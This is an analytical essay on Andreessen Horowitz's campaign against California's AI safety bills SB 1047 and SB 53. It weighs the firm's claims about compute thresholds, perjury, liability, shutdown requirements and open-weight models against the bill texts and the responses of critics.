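# How Andreessen Horowitz's policy leaders argued against California's SB 1047 and SB 53

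## The two California bills and who spoke for Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies. In 2024 its partners and lawyers campaigned against Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The firm criticised SB 53 too, arguing mainly that Congress, not the states, should regulate how companies build AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

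Both bills sort models by how much computing went into training them. Training means feeding a model data and adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Computing is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and the bills use the total over the whole training run, not the number per second. The threshold in each bill is 10^26 operations. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), put this at roughly ten times the computing used to train any existing model. That estimate was probably too high. In August Andreessen Horowitz, in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener, counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly a third of the threshold.

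Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change what it does, and it usually takes far less computing than the original training. In this debate, an "open-source" or "open-weight" model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 changed several times on its way through the legislature, so whether a criticism is accurate can depend on which version it addressed. This paragraph describes the bill as the privacy committee rewrote it in June 2024. It applied to "covered models", which were models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, or models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A copy of a covered model with less fine-tuning than that, or none, was a "derivative", and the original developer kept some responsibility for it. From 2027 a new state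 office, the Frontier Model Division, could change the computing thresholds but not the $100 million floor.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting on its own in ways that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did them; and other comparably serious harms. It excluded harm from information a model gave out if the public could already get that information elsewhere.

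Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by saying that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The developer also had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any derivatives under the developer's control.

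Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not have released the model. From 2028, it would also have needed a certificate from a state-accredited outside auditor. Each year, a senior officer would have had to certify compliance to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

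The Attorney General would have enforced these requirements. A court could have ordered a shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also have sought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The June text based the penalty on development costs excluding labour, but by August it was based on the cost of computing power. For a model at the $100 million floor, the maximum penalties would have been roughly $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

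Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a "limited duty exemption" that let a developer escape most of the bill by certifying, before training, that its model would lack hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it in June. That put every covered model under the full set of duties, which the Chamber surely did not want. The change matters for dating Andreessen Horowitz's arguments, because the firm's first podcast on the bill came out before it and the firm's long legal letter came out after it. Wiener amended the bill again in August, before it went to the governor.

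### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom's main complaint, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), was that the bill used size to decide which models to cover, which he thought was a poor guide to danger. He did not reject state regulation itself, and after the veto he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to work out what a better law would look like. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Li had opposed SB 1047.

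The working group published its final report in June 2025. The group reasoned that the companies building frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) hold the best information about the risks, and that outsiders can't make sensible policy without it. It drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. It therefore recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and that the state collect reports of things going wrong. It also told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that from existing tools such as search engines.

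SB 53 follows much of this advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), described it as "much narrower than its predecessor". The law covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it secures the weights. The law doesn't prescribe the framework's standards.

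Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. A smaller company's report is a short list of facts, such as the release date, the languages and the intended uses. A large company must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Employees who work on safety risks are protected if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

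| | SB 1047 (mid-2024 text, vetoed) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuned from such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
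| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, risk assessment, yearly certification under penalty of perjury | Published safety framework, transparency reports |
| Can the law block a release? | Yes, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No |
| Outside audit | Compulsory from 2028 | Not compulsory; large developers describe their use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
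| On breach | Court orders up to shutdown or deletion; penalties up to 10% of the model's cost, then 30% | Civil penalty up to $1 million |

The legislature had scaled back SB 53 before it reached the governor. Earlier drafts had compulsory audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million. The final maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The working group's three leaders still welcomed the result. In the announcement by the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), they wrote that it "moves us towards" their principle of "trust but verify". The law seems to rely more on trust than on verification.

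### The firm and its speakers

In its August 2024 letter, Andreessen Horowitz described itself as a leading investor in startups and open-source developers, with over $35 billion in committed capital and holdings in nearly 100 AI development firms. The $35 billion is money that investors have promised to the firm's funds for all purposes, not only AI. The firm reasonably offered these figures as evidence of expertise, but they also mean that it had a large financial stake in how California treated small and open-source developers. It calls startups and small developers "Little Tech", in contrast to the largest technology companies, and presents its policy work as a defence of them.

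Five people spoke for the firm most often. Of these, Anjney Midha's role has changed the most. Casado (2023), in *Anjney Midha*, announced that he was joining as a general partner (one of the firm's senior investors) to lead its growing AI work, and he still held that post when he criticised SB 1047 in June 2024. The Information has since called him a "former Andreessen Horowitz general partner" and reported on his new company, AMP, which is building shared access to AI servers. In June 2026, the firm's profile of him, a16z's *Anjney Midha*, still listed him as a venture partner with seats on the boards of Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, among others. The profile also lists Anthropic among his personal investments. Anthropic supported SB 53, so his financial interests did not all favor the same side.

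Martin Casado, who wrote the post welcoming Midha, is also a general partner and was among the most forceful opponents of SB 1047. Jai Ramaswamy was the firm's chief legal officer in 2024 and later took charge of policy as well. Matt Perault became head of AI policy in late 2024, so his work for the firm concerns SB 53 and federal law. Collin McCune runs government affairs, which deals with legislators.

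### The campaign

The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, before most of the technology industry had noticed it. The firm's public response began on 6 June with a podcast, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), in which Midha and Derrick Harris, the firm's venture editor, went through the bill and urged listeners to read it and spread the word. The firm also published an edited transcript in question-and-answer form. A notice on the podcast page attributes the views in such posts to the individuals who express them, not to the firm, so Midha's claims there are formally his own.

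Later that month the firm published an open letter and put up a website, StopSB1047. The letter, as quoted by Goldman, warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment. Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young startups, had already gathered more than 140 of them behind its own letter opposing the bill, according to From the New World, a newsletter that also opposed it. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun also opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are at least as eminent, supported it.

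Wiener replied on 1 July with an open letter to both investment firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He went through their claims one at a time, under headings such as "False claim that SB 1047 creates new liability for startups". He also complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. The next day the Assembly's judiciary committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 1, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

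The firm answered a month later, in a 14-page, footnoted letter from Ramaswamy dated 2 August. Ramaswamy raises seven objections: the bill's reach over startups, its criminal penalties, its civil liability, its effect on California's economy, its vagueness, the shutdown requirement and its treatment of open-source models. Ramaswamy also argues that the bill would violate the US Constitution and duplicate existing criminal law. The letter is the most useful of the 2024 statements for testing the firm's case, because it was written on the firm's behalf and cites the bill section by section.

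After the veto, Brice reported in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (December 2024) that Casado wanted to step back from the debate. From 2025, the firm made its case largely through essays by Perault. These argue in general terms about what states and Congress should each regulate, rather than disputing individual clauses as the firm had in the summer of 2024.

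### Who answered them

State Senator Scott Wiener, who authored both bills, was the main person to respond to the firm's arguments. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help to develop it and argue for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode. SB 53's were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project.

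Nathan Calvin, a lawyer, worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and later joined Encode, so he too speaks as a party to the dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Aaronson had no such role. Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI and published long, detailed analyses of SB 1047 as it changed. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI, defended the bill on his blog.

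## Whether SB 1047 would have reached startups and made developers liable

Andreessen Horowitz told startup founders that SB 1047 would soon apply to them and might send them to jail. Wiener told them that it covered only a few large companies and added almost nothing to their legal risk. The firm was wrong about most of the startups it spoke for, though it found a gap in the fine-tuning rule. Wiener was mostly right about which companies the bill covered, but he understated its effect on them.

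### Falling costs and the $100 million floor

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) argued that a threshold of 10^26 operations would soon fall behind the frontier. Computing gets cheaper and algorithms more efficient, so a much smaller training run would soon produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Midha concluded that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models" than those of the technology giants.

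Better algorithms take capable models out of a law that only counts operations, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. They bring models in only if the law also covers them by capability, as an early draft did. The sponsors' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* described the draft's scope as models above 10^26 operations "and other models with similar capabilities". Midha had a good point about that draft, because a small company could have matched a 2024 giant's models a few years later on a modest budget and been covered.

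The bill's wording had changed by 5 June 2024, the day before the firm's podcast came out. The 5 June text, reproduced in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required a newly trained model to exceed both the computing threshold and the $100 million floor. As computing got cheaper, models above the computing threshold would therefore fall outside the law if their cost dropped below $100 million.

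Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what a leading AI chip managed in 2024. The time needed for 10^26 operations is then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

The bill covers the model if the run costs about $139 million, at $2 per chip-hour, but not if it costs about $69 million, at $1 per chip-hour. Below $1.44 per chip-hour, a developer could use more than 10^26 operations and still have no obligations under the bill.

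Midha knew about the dollar test because the interviewer asked him about it. He replied that it had "the same fundamental flaws" as the computing threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. He also asked whether the cost of training includes data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs and human feedback. The 5 June text had already settled most of this. It counted only computing power, at the average market price of cloud computing as reasonably assessed by the developer. It was not clear whether earlier runs counted. That is a fair question for a company spending close to $100 million on computing, but few small developers spend that much.

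### Rich startups, fine-tuning and derivatives

Ramaswamy made stronger arguments about scope in Andreessen Horowitz's August letter. He was responding to the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

Ramaswamy wrote that even early-stage AI startups routinely have training costs above $100 million, citing as evidence startups that had raised well over that sum. But money raised is a poor measure of training costs, because startups also have to pay staff, buy data and run experiments, and the bill counted only the computing used to train a single model. Still, a startup that raised $1 billion could easily have crossed the threshold, and the bill had no exemption for young companies, so Wiener went too far in saying that "startups aren't covered". The law firm Morgan Lewis was more accurate in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for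 Developers* (2024), where it wrote that the requirements were "less likely to impact AI startups, at least in the near term".

Ramaswamy found a gap in the bill's treatment of fine-tuning. The July text set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned models but no dollar floor. Wiener had written that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, although another passage of his letter mentioned the fine-tuning rule. At the prices in the example above, that much fine-tuning costs about $42 million, which is still far beyond most startups. But Midha's argument about falling costs does hold here, because without a floor, every fall in the price of computing would have let smaller companies reach the threshold. At a quarter of the price, the cost would have been about $10 million.

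Starting in 2027, the Frontier Model Division could also have lowered the fine-tuning threshold. Ramaswamy exaggerated in complaining that it could do so with no "requirements or guardrails". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had required any new threshold to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models that posed the greatest risk. But the committee's analysis also gave a reason to expect a lower threshold. The committee noted that OpenAI's models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), whereas leaked figures suggest GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion, or 65 million times as many. If a little fine-tuning can make a safe model dangerous, a regulator might well want to make more fine-tuners responsible.

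Ramaswamy's argument was weaker when he measured existing models against the fine-tuning threshold. He counted three, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. None of them was made by fine-tuning a covered model, so the threshold that applied was 10^26 operations, which none had reached.

Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that pace the largest models would go from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about ten months, so the bill would soon have covered more models, as he claimed. But startups would not necessarily have built them. Ramaswamy also invoked Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years at little extra cost. If the price of computing halves every two years while training runs grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, spending on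 the largest runs nearly triples annually, which few startups can sustain. A startup a few years behind would get its 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

The letter compared the thresholds to export controls from the 1990s, whose limits on "supercomputers" would cover a modern smartphone. Those controls were based on speed, so they lacked a $100 million cost threshold like SB 1047's, which would have excluded the smartphone.

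Finally, Ramaswamy argued that the bill set no threshold for "derivatives", so that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to it. This was wrong. The bill placed its duties on a "developer", which the California Legislature defined in July as someone who initially trains a covered model or fine-tunes one above the threshold. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also found that the firm had misinterpreted the definition. A startup that adapted a covered model for customer service, for example, would have had no duties under these rules. The original developer would have stayed responsible, which raises a separate problem for open-source models.

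### Perjury

Midha warned that no rational founder would "risk jail time" to advance AI. The crime was perjury, which a senior officer could commit by lying in the yearly certificate of compliance. Under the July text, the officer had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

Wiener answered that perjury requires an intentional lie, so honest mistakes and wrong predictions don't count. Ramaswamy conceded that this was "generally correct", but objected to what officers would have to swear to. He argued that nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster, so an officer would have to decide which remote dangers to list and might face prosecution for leaving one out.

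Wiener had the stronger argument about criminal law. An officer whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong has not knowingly made a false statement. Brookings took the same view and added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them, because intent is hard to prove. It also noted a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

Ramaswamy's practical point is stronger. Lawyers would probably advise officers to list every conceivable risk, so regulators would learn less from the certificates. Andreessen Horowitz cited research on financial reporting by Joost Impink and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The letter's argument about what startups would pay for outside lawyers is weaker, because a company that had to sign a certificate would already have spent tens of millions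 of dollars on computing.

Ramaswamy also wrote that no software developer had ever had to certify a product's risks under penalty of perjury before putting it on the market. The July bill would not have required that either, because the first certificate was due within 30 days after release.

### Civil liability and penalties

Wiener's main reply on civil liability was that developers already faced it. Under existing tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, anyone a model injures can sue its developer, large or small. He said SB 1047 added a much narrower liability, under which only the Attorney General could sue the developer of a covered model who had neglected safety, and only "if a catastrophe then occurs".

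The last condition was not in the bill. The California Legislature's July text let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty for any violation from 2026 on, whether or not anyone came to harm. A company could have been penalized just for not writing a safety protocol. The text required harm or an imminent threat only for court orders, such as an order to shut down a model. The version in print when Wiener wrote, two days before the July text, drew the same distinction.

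Ramaswamy was right that the bill created new liability, but his account of existing law was less convincing. He argued that tort liability for software is limited because contracts between developers and users usually bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss", meaning financial loss without injury or property damage. But SB 1047 mainly covered mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, and most victims would have had no contract with the developer. His better point was that the bill imposed duties before release, such as cybersecurity and a written protocol, whereas even strict product liability begins only when a company sells or distributes something.

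Andreessen Horowitz called the penalties "massive". For the $139 million model in the example, the maximum would be about $14 million (10% of computing cost) for a first violation and $42 million (30%) for later ones. These are large sums, though a company that pays $139 million for one training run could probably survive the first penalty. The July text also allowed damages, punitive damages and legal fees. Ramaswamy added that startups might suddenly lose a model they relied on "if the AG orders the developer to shut down", but only a court could have ordered a shutdown.

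### Was "reasonable assurance" too vague?

Midha claimed that developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for harm, which he called proving a negative. The bill never required that, and even the early exemption for safe models, which was optional, required only "reasonable assurance".

Ramaswamy made the more careful complaint that the bill left the phrase undefined, except to specify that it did not mean certainty. He was right, and this was probably the firm's best legal objection. A developer would have had to decide before training whether its protocol met the standard, with little to rely on except guidance the state had not yet written. Ramaswamy also argued that courts may strike down vague laws, especially those with criminal penalties.

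He was less persuasive about the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, which he said might cover ordinary software because it left words such as "outputs" and "influence" undefined. Wiener replied that the definition resembled those in President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act. Ordinary software also doesn't take 10^26 operations to train, so the bill's size thresholds excluded it however loosely the bill defined AI.

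### What the August amendments changed

Wiener accepted a long list of amendments in August. According to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the main ones removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division and introduced a new standard of care and a new threshold for fine-tuning. The California Legislature's final text confirms this, with some qualifications.

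| Subject of the objection | July text | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury | Yearly certificate under penalty of perjury | Yearly signed statement, with no perjury clause |
| New state agency | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board approves changes to the thresholds |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuning | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |
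| Civil penalties | For any violation | Only for violations that cause injury, death, property damage or theft, or that threaten public safety |
| Confidential documents | No protection from public records requests, according to Ramaswamy | Safety protocols and audit reports exempt from such requests |

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and courts have applied it for centuries. The final bill also listed four things for a court to weigh: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. Brookings thought the change probably meant less rigour in safety and more legal certainty.

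The $10 million floor, which no state agency could have lowered, closed most of the gap that Ramaswamy had found in the fine-tuning rule. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz expected computing to become so cheap by 2027 that the dollar floors would decide who was covered. The final definition of a derivative was clumsily drafted. Read literally, it left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, so those copies were neither derivatives nor covered models. Mowshowitz assumed that the original developer would be responsible for them, which is surely what the legislature intended.

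The new agency was only partly eliminated. The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine, and the existing Government Operations Agency took over updating the thresholds.

Some changes made the bill stricter. Compulsory audits would have begun in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have had to publish their protocols with sensitive parts removed. The final text also no longer required harm or an imminent threat before a court could order a developer to act. Brookings wrongly wrote that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. Mowshowitz correctly wrote that a developer could not be fined without harm or an imminent risk, but that the state could still ask a court to make a careless developer comply.

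Andreessen Horowitz was not solely responsible for the amendments. Mowshowitz attributed many of them to Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if the legislature changed it, and Brookings also attributed the limit on penalties to Anthropic. The amendments did not satisfy every critic outside the industry. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

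### How Newsom's reasons compare with the firm's

Like Andreessen Horowitz, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to judging models by their size. The firm feared that the thresholds would catch too many small developers, whereas Newsom feared that they would miss small models, which might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the law would give the public "a false sense of security". He did not mention perjury, civil penalties, vagueness or startups.

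Newsom gave the firm the veto it wanted but did not adopt most of its case. He came closest to its position when he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Midha had likewise wanted lawmakers to regulate high-risk applications, but he also wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and called the safety concerns "largely science fiction". Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, called for mandatory safety protocols and explicitly rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

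Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates the bill, which would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But Newsom's own position was difficult because the $100 million floor that protected startups would also have exempted cheap but dangerous models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had admitted in June that the legislature might have to pass another law if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved capable of critical harm. A bill that met Newsom's objection would have had to reach smaller developers, which Andreessen Horowitz was trying to prevent. The law he signed a year later kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

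## Open-source models and the proposal to regulate uses instead of models

Few startups would have trained a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover, but many build on models that larger companies give away. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would make those companies stop releasing them. This was its best argument on behalf of small developers, because it didn't depend on the bill applying to them. Calvin, who helped draft the bill, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that people could object to this part of the bill in good faith.

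A company that keeps its weights private and sells access can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair a safeguard that fails and switch the model off. Once a company has published its weights, it can do none of this to other people's copies, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. A duty to prevent misuse is therefore harder for an open developer to meet, even if the legal wording is the same for both, and the only sure way to comply may be not to publish.

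Midha thought this would badly hurt the whole industry. He pointed to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google developed and published it, and OpenAI then built on it.

Wiener had told the firm that the bill offered "protections for open source". In Andreessen Horowitz's August letter, Ramaswamy replied that it contained none, and he was essentially right. The bill would have given the open-source community a seat on the new board, an advisory committee and a chance to comment on regulations, but would not have relieved it of any duty. The one concrete benefit, a tax credit, needed a separate law, and the June draft by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contemplated credits only for open models that the bill did not cover. Ramaswamy's prediction that the advisory committee's guidelines would become an extra burden on large open models was less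 convincing, because the guidelines in the same draft were meant for models that "lack the ability to cause or enable critical harms".

Midha compared the bill to holding carmakers liable "for every accident caused by a driver who's modified their car". But the bill covered only critical harms, and it required reasonable precautions, not a guarantee. Calvin, answering a similar comparison with engine makers, said that a manufacturer can be liable if its engine explodes under some kinds of misuse and a reasonable alternative design would not have. Models also differ from cars. A carmaker can recall a dangerous car, and each driver has to modify their own, but a developer can't recall published weights, and one person who strips the safeguards from a model can share the result with everyone. This difference helps both sides, because it gives developers good reason to be careful before publishing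 weights and to fear being held responsible afterwards.

### The shutdown clause

SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". If that had included every downloaded copy, no developer could have published a model's weights and still complied. Wiener wrote on 1 July that the requirement "only applies to models within the control of the developer". Ramaswamy answered a month later that this was "not accurate".

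The clause had just changed. In early June it covered copies on computers in the "custody, control, or possession" of the developer or of a company running a computing cluster. It exempted models obtained under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, which describes a typical open-source licence. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exemption was hard to interpret, so the committee replaced the whole definition. A full shutdown now meant stopping "any of the following":

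1. training that is still under way
2. "A covered model"
3. every derivative "controlled by a developer"

The European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law for the Council of Europe, reproduced this wording in its summary of the bill. Ramaswamy pointed out that the words "controlled by a developer" appear only in the third item. He concluded that developers had to be able to shut down every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not".

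Ramaswamy read the grammar correctly but left out another definition. The bill counted "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative, so the third item excluded a downloaded copy once it was out of the developer's control. That left the second item covering little except the developer's own original. Courts also consult legislative history when a text is ambiguous, as Ramaswamy noted, and the committee had written that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control". Wiener was therefore right about what the clause did, but wrong to say that the recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". When the committee tidied up the definition, it removed the one exemption written with open licences in mind and created the gap that Ramaswamy found.

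The legislature closed this gap in August, after Ramaswamy's letter. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists amendments on 19 and 22 August, and the final version of the second item is "A covered model controlled by a developer". The legislature also changed "any of the following" to "all of the following". Read literally, the old wording would have let a developer comply by being able to stop only the training, a flaw that neither man had mentioned.

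Ramaswamy also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch as they do back doors in encryption. This would have been a serious problem if the bill had required special code inside the model, but the committee had rewritten the definition so that developers could build the capability into the hardware instead. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill let developers choose the method, and being able to turn off their own servers doesn't create a back door. Ramaswamy added that every developer would need a kill switch because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered, but a company about to spend $100 million on computing surely does know.

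Other people's copies could still be shut down in one narrow case. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to be able to cut off the customer's access and shut down any models the customer was running.

### What a developer would still have owed before publishing weights

The August amendments did not settle the harder question of what a developer must do before release. The California Legislature's final text required developers to take reasonable care to prevent both the original model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. Developers also had to explain how their tests addressed later modifications, which the text defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk also covered its derivatives. Anyone planning to publish weights would therefore have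 had to judge the model roughly as it would behave without its safeguards.

Calvin imagined a future model in Meta's open Llama family that could easily find ways to attack critical infrastructure. In his example, Meta discovers this, trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. Someone then cheaply removes the refusals and causes a catastrophe. Calvin didn't think Meta should be able to say it bore no responsibility for something so foreseeable.

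In the comments below his post *In Support of SB 1047* (2024), Aaronson imagined a model that could help almost anyone start a pandemic, published with safeguards that a day of computing could remove. If fear of liability stopped the developer from publishing it, he wrote, "that's not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect". He compared taking derivative models out of the bill to taking the individual mandate out of Obamacare.

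He was replying to readers who accepted safety testing in principle but doubted that anyone could do what the bill required. One of them, Nick Moran, noted that the bill limited the developer's responsibility for fine-tuned copies but set no such limit for other modifications, however much someone spent on them. Moran's example was LoRA, a popular technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it might not count as "fine-tuning". Developers would also have had to consider software that other people might later combine with the model. Moran concluded that the bill "effectively outlaws releasing the weights of a covered model".

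The privacy committee had similar doubts, even though it supported the bill. Under its June draft, the original developer was responsible for a model's safety even after someone else had fine-tuned it using almost a third of the minimum computing power for a covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. Its remedy was to let a state agency revise the threshold later. After the next round of changes, Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, which criticized the bill, still predicted that large open models would be hard to develop or use in California because developers had to prevent harmful modifications.

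Moran's conclusion is too strong. The final bill banned only unreasonable risks. It excluded harm from publicly available information, as well as harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm. A developer could have published a model if tests showed that it added little danger even with its safeguards removed. But the bill probably would have amounted to a ban on openly releasing a model that was dangerous without its safeguards, while a closed developer could have sold access to the same model with monitoring and filters. Between those cases, developers would have had to guess what a court would find reasonable, and they could not have withdrawn the weights if they guessed wrong. The four factors that the bill gave courts for judging reasonable care did not include the benefits of openness.

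It is less clear how much this would have mattered in practice. Casado said that if the bill had been in force in August 2024, Meta might have stopped releasing its models, because its training runs cost over $100 million. Calvin replied that, by the best estimates he had seen, Meta's largest open model had cost well under that, so the bill didn't cover it. He added that the best open model below the threshold would keep improving as computing got cheaper. Casado and Ramaswamy cited Meta's decision to withhold a model from the European Union, but Calvin thought such decisions had more to do with privacy and antitrust rules. Ramaswamy's other example, Apple, fits Calvin's explanation, since the article he cited was about the EU's law on large technology platforms.

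### The firm's alternative

Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". He called models "neutral pieces of technology", no different from databases, and said the law should target people who misuse them. He also wanted the government to invest in AI for defence against attacks. Ramaswamy added that federal law already prohibits making weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks, so a law aimed at AI would bring "little marginal benefit". Perault later made this the firm's general position in his essay *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), where he argued for punishing harmful uses under existing law.

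Casado's version was more conditional. He gave it in August 2024 on the podcast *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, whose host, Sriram Krishnan, also worked at the firm and opposed the bill. Casado said that new rules for software should fit with existing ones and respond to a marginal risk. He measured that risk against what people could already do with ordinary software and a network connection. He thought the early internet had met this test because countries that relied on it became more vulnerable than those that didn't, and because the Morris worm, a self-spreading program released in 1988, had disabled computers. He said AI had produced no comparable example and that researchers such as Dawn Song of Berkeley still considered its marginal risk an open question. He would fund research on that question first and, if it came too slowly, regulate particular applications, such as deepfakes and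 sexual images of children.

The bill partly accounted for marginal risk by excluding harm from publicly available information and harm that the developer's actions had not caused or materially enabled. According to the section-by-section summary, judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway. But Casado wanted evidence of marginal risk before the legislature acted, whereas the bill would have made each developer look for it before releasing a model.

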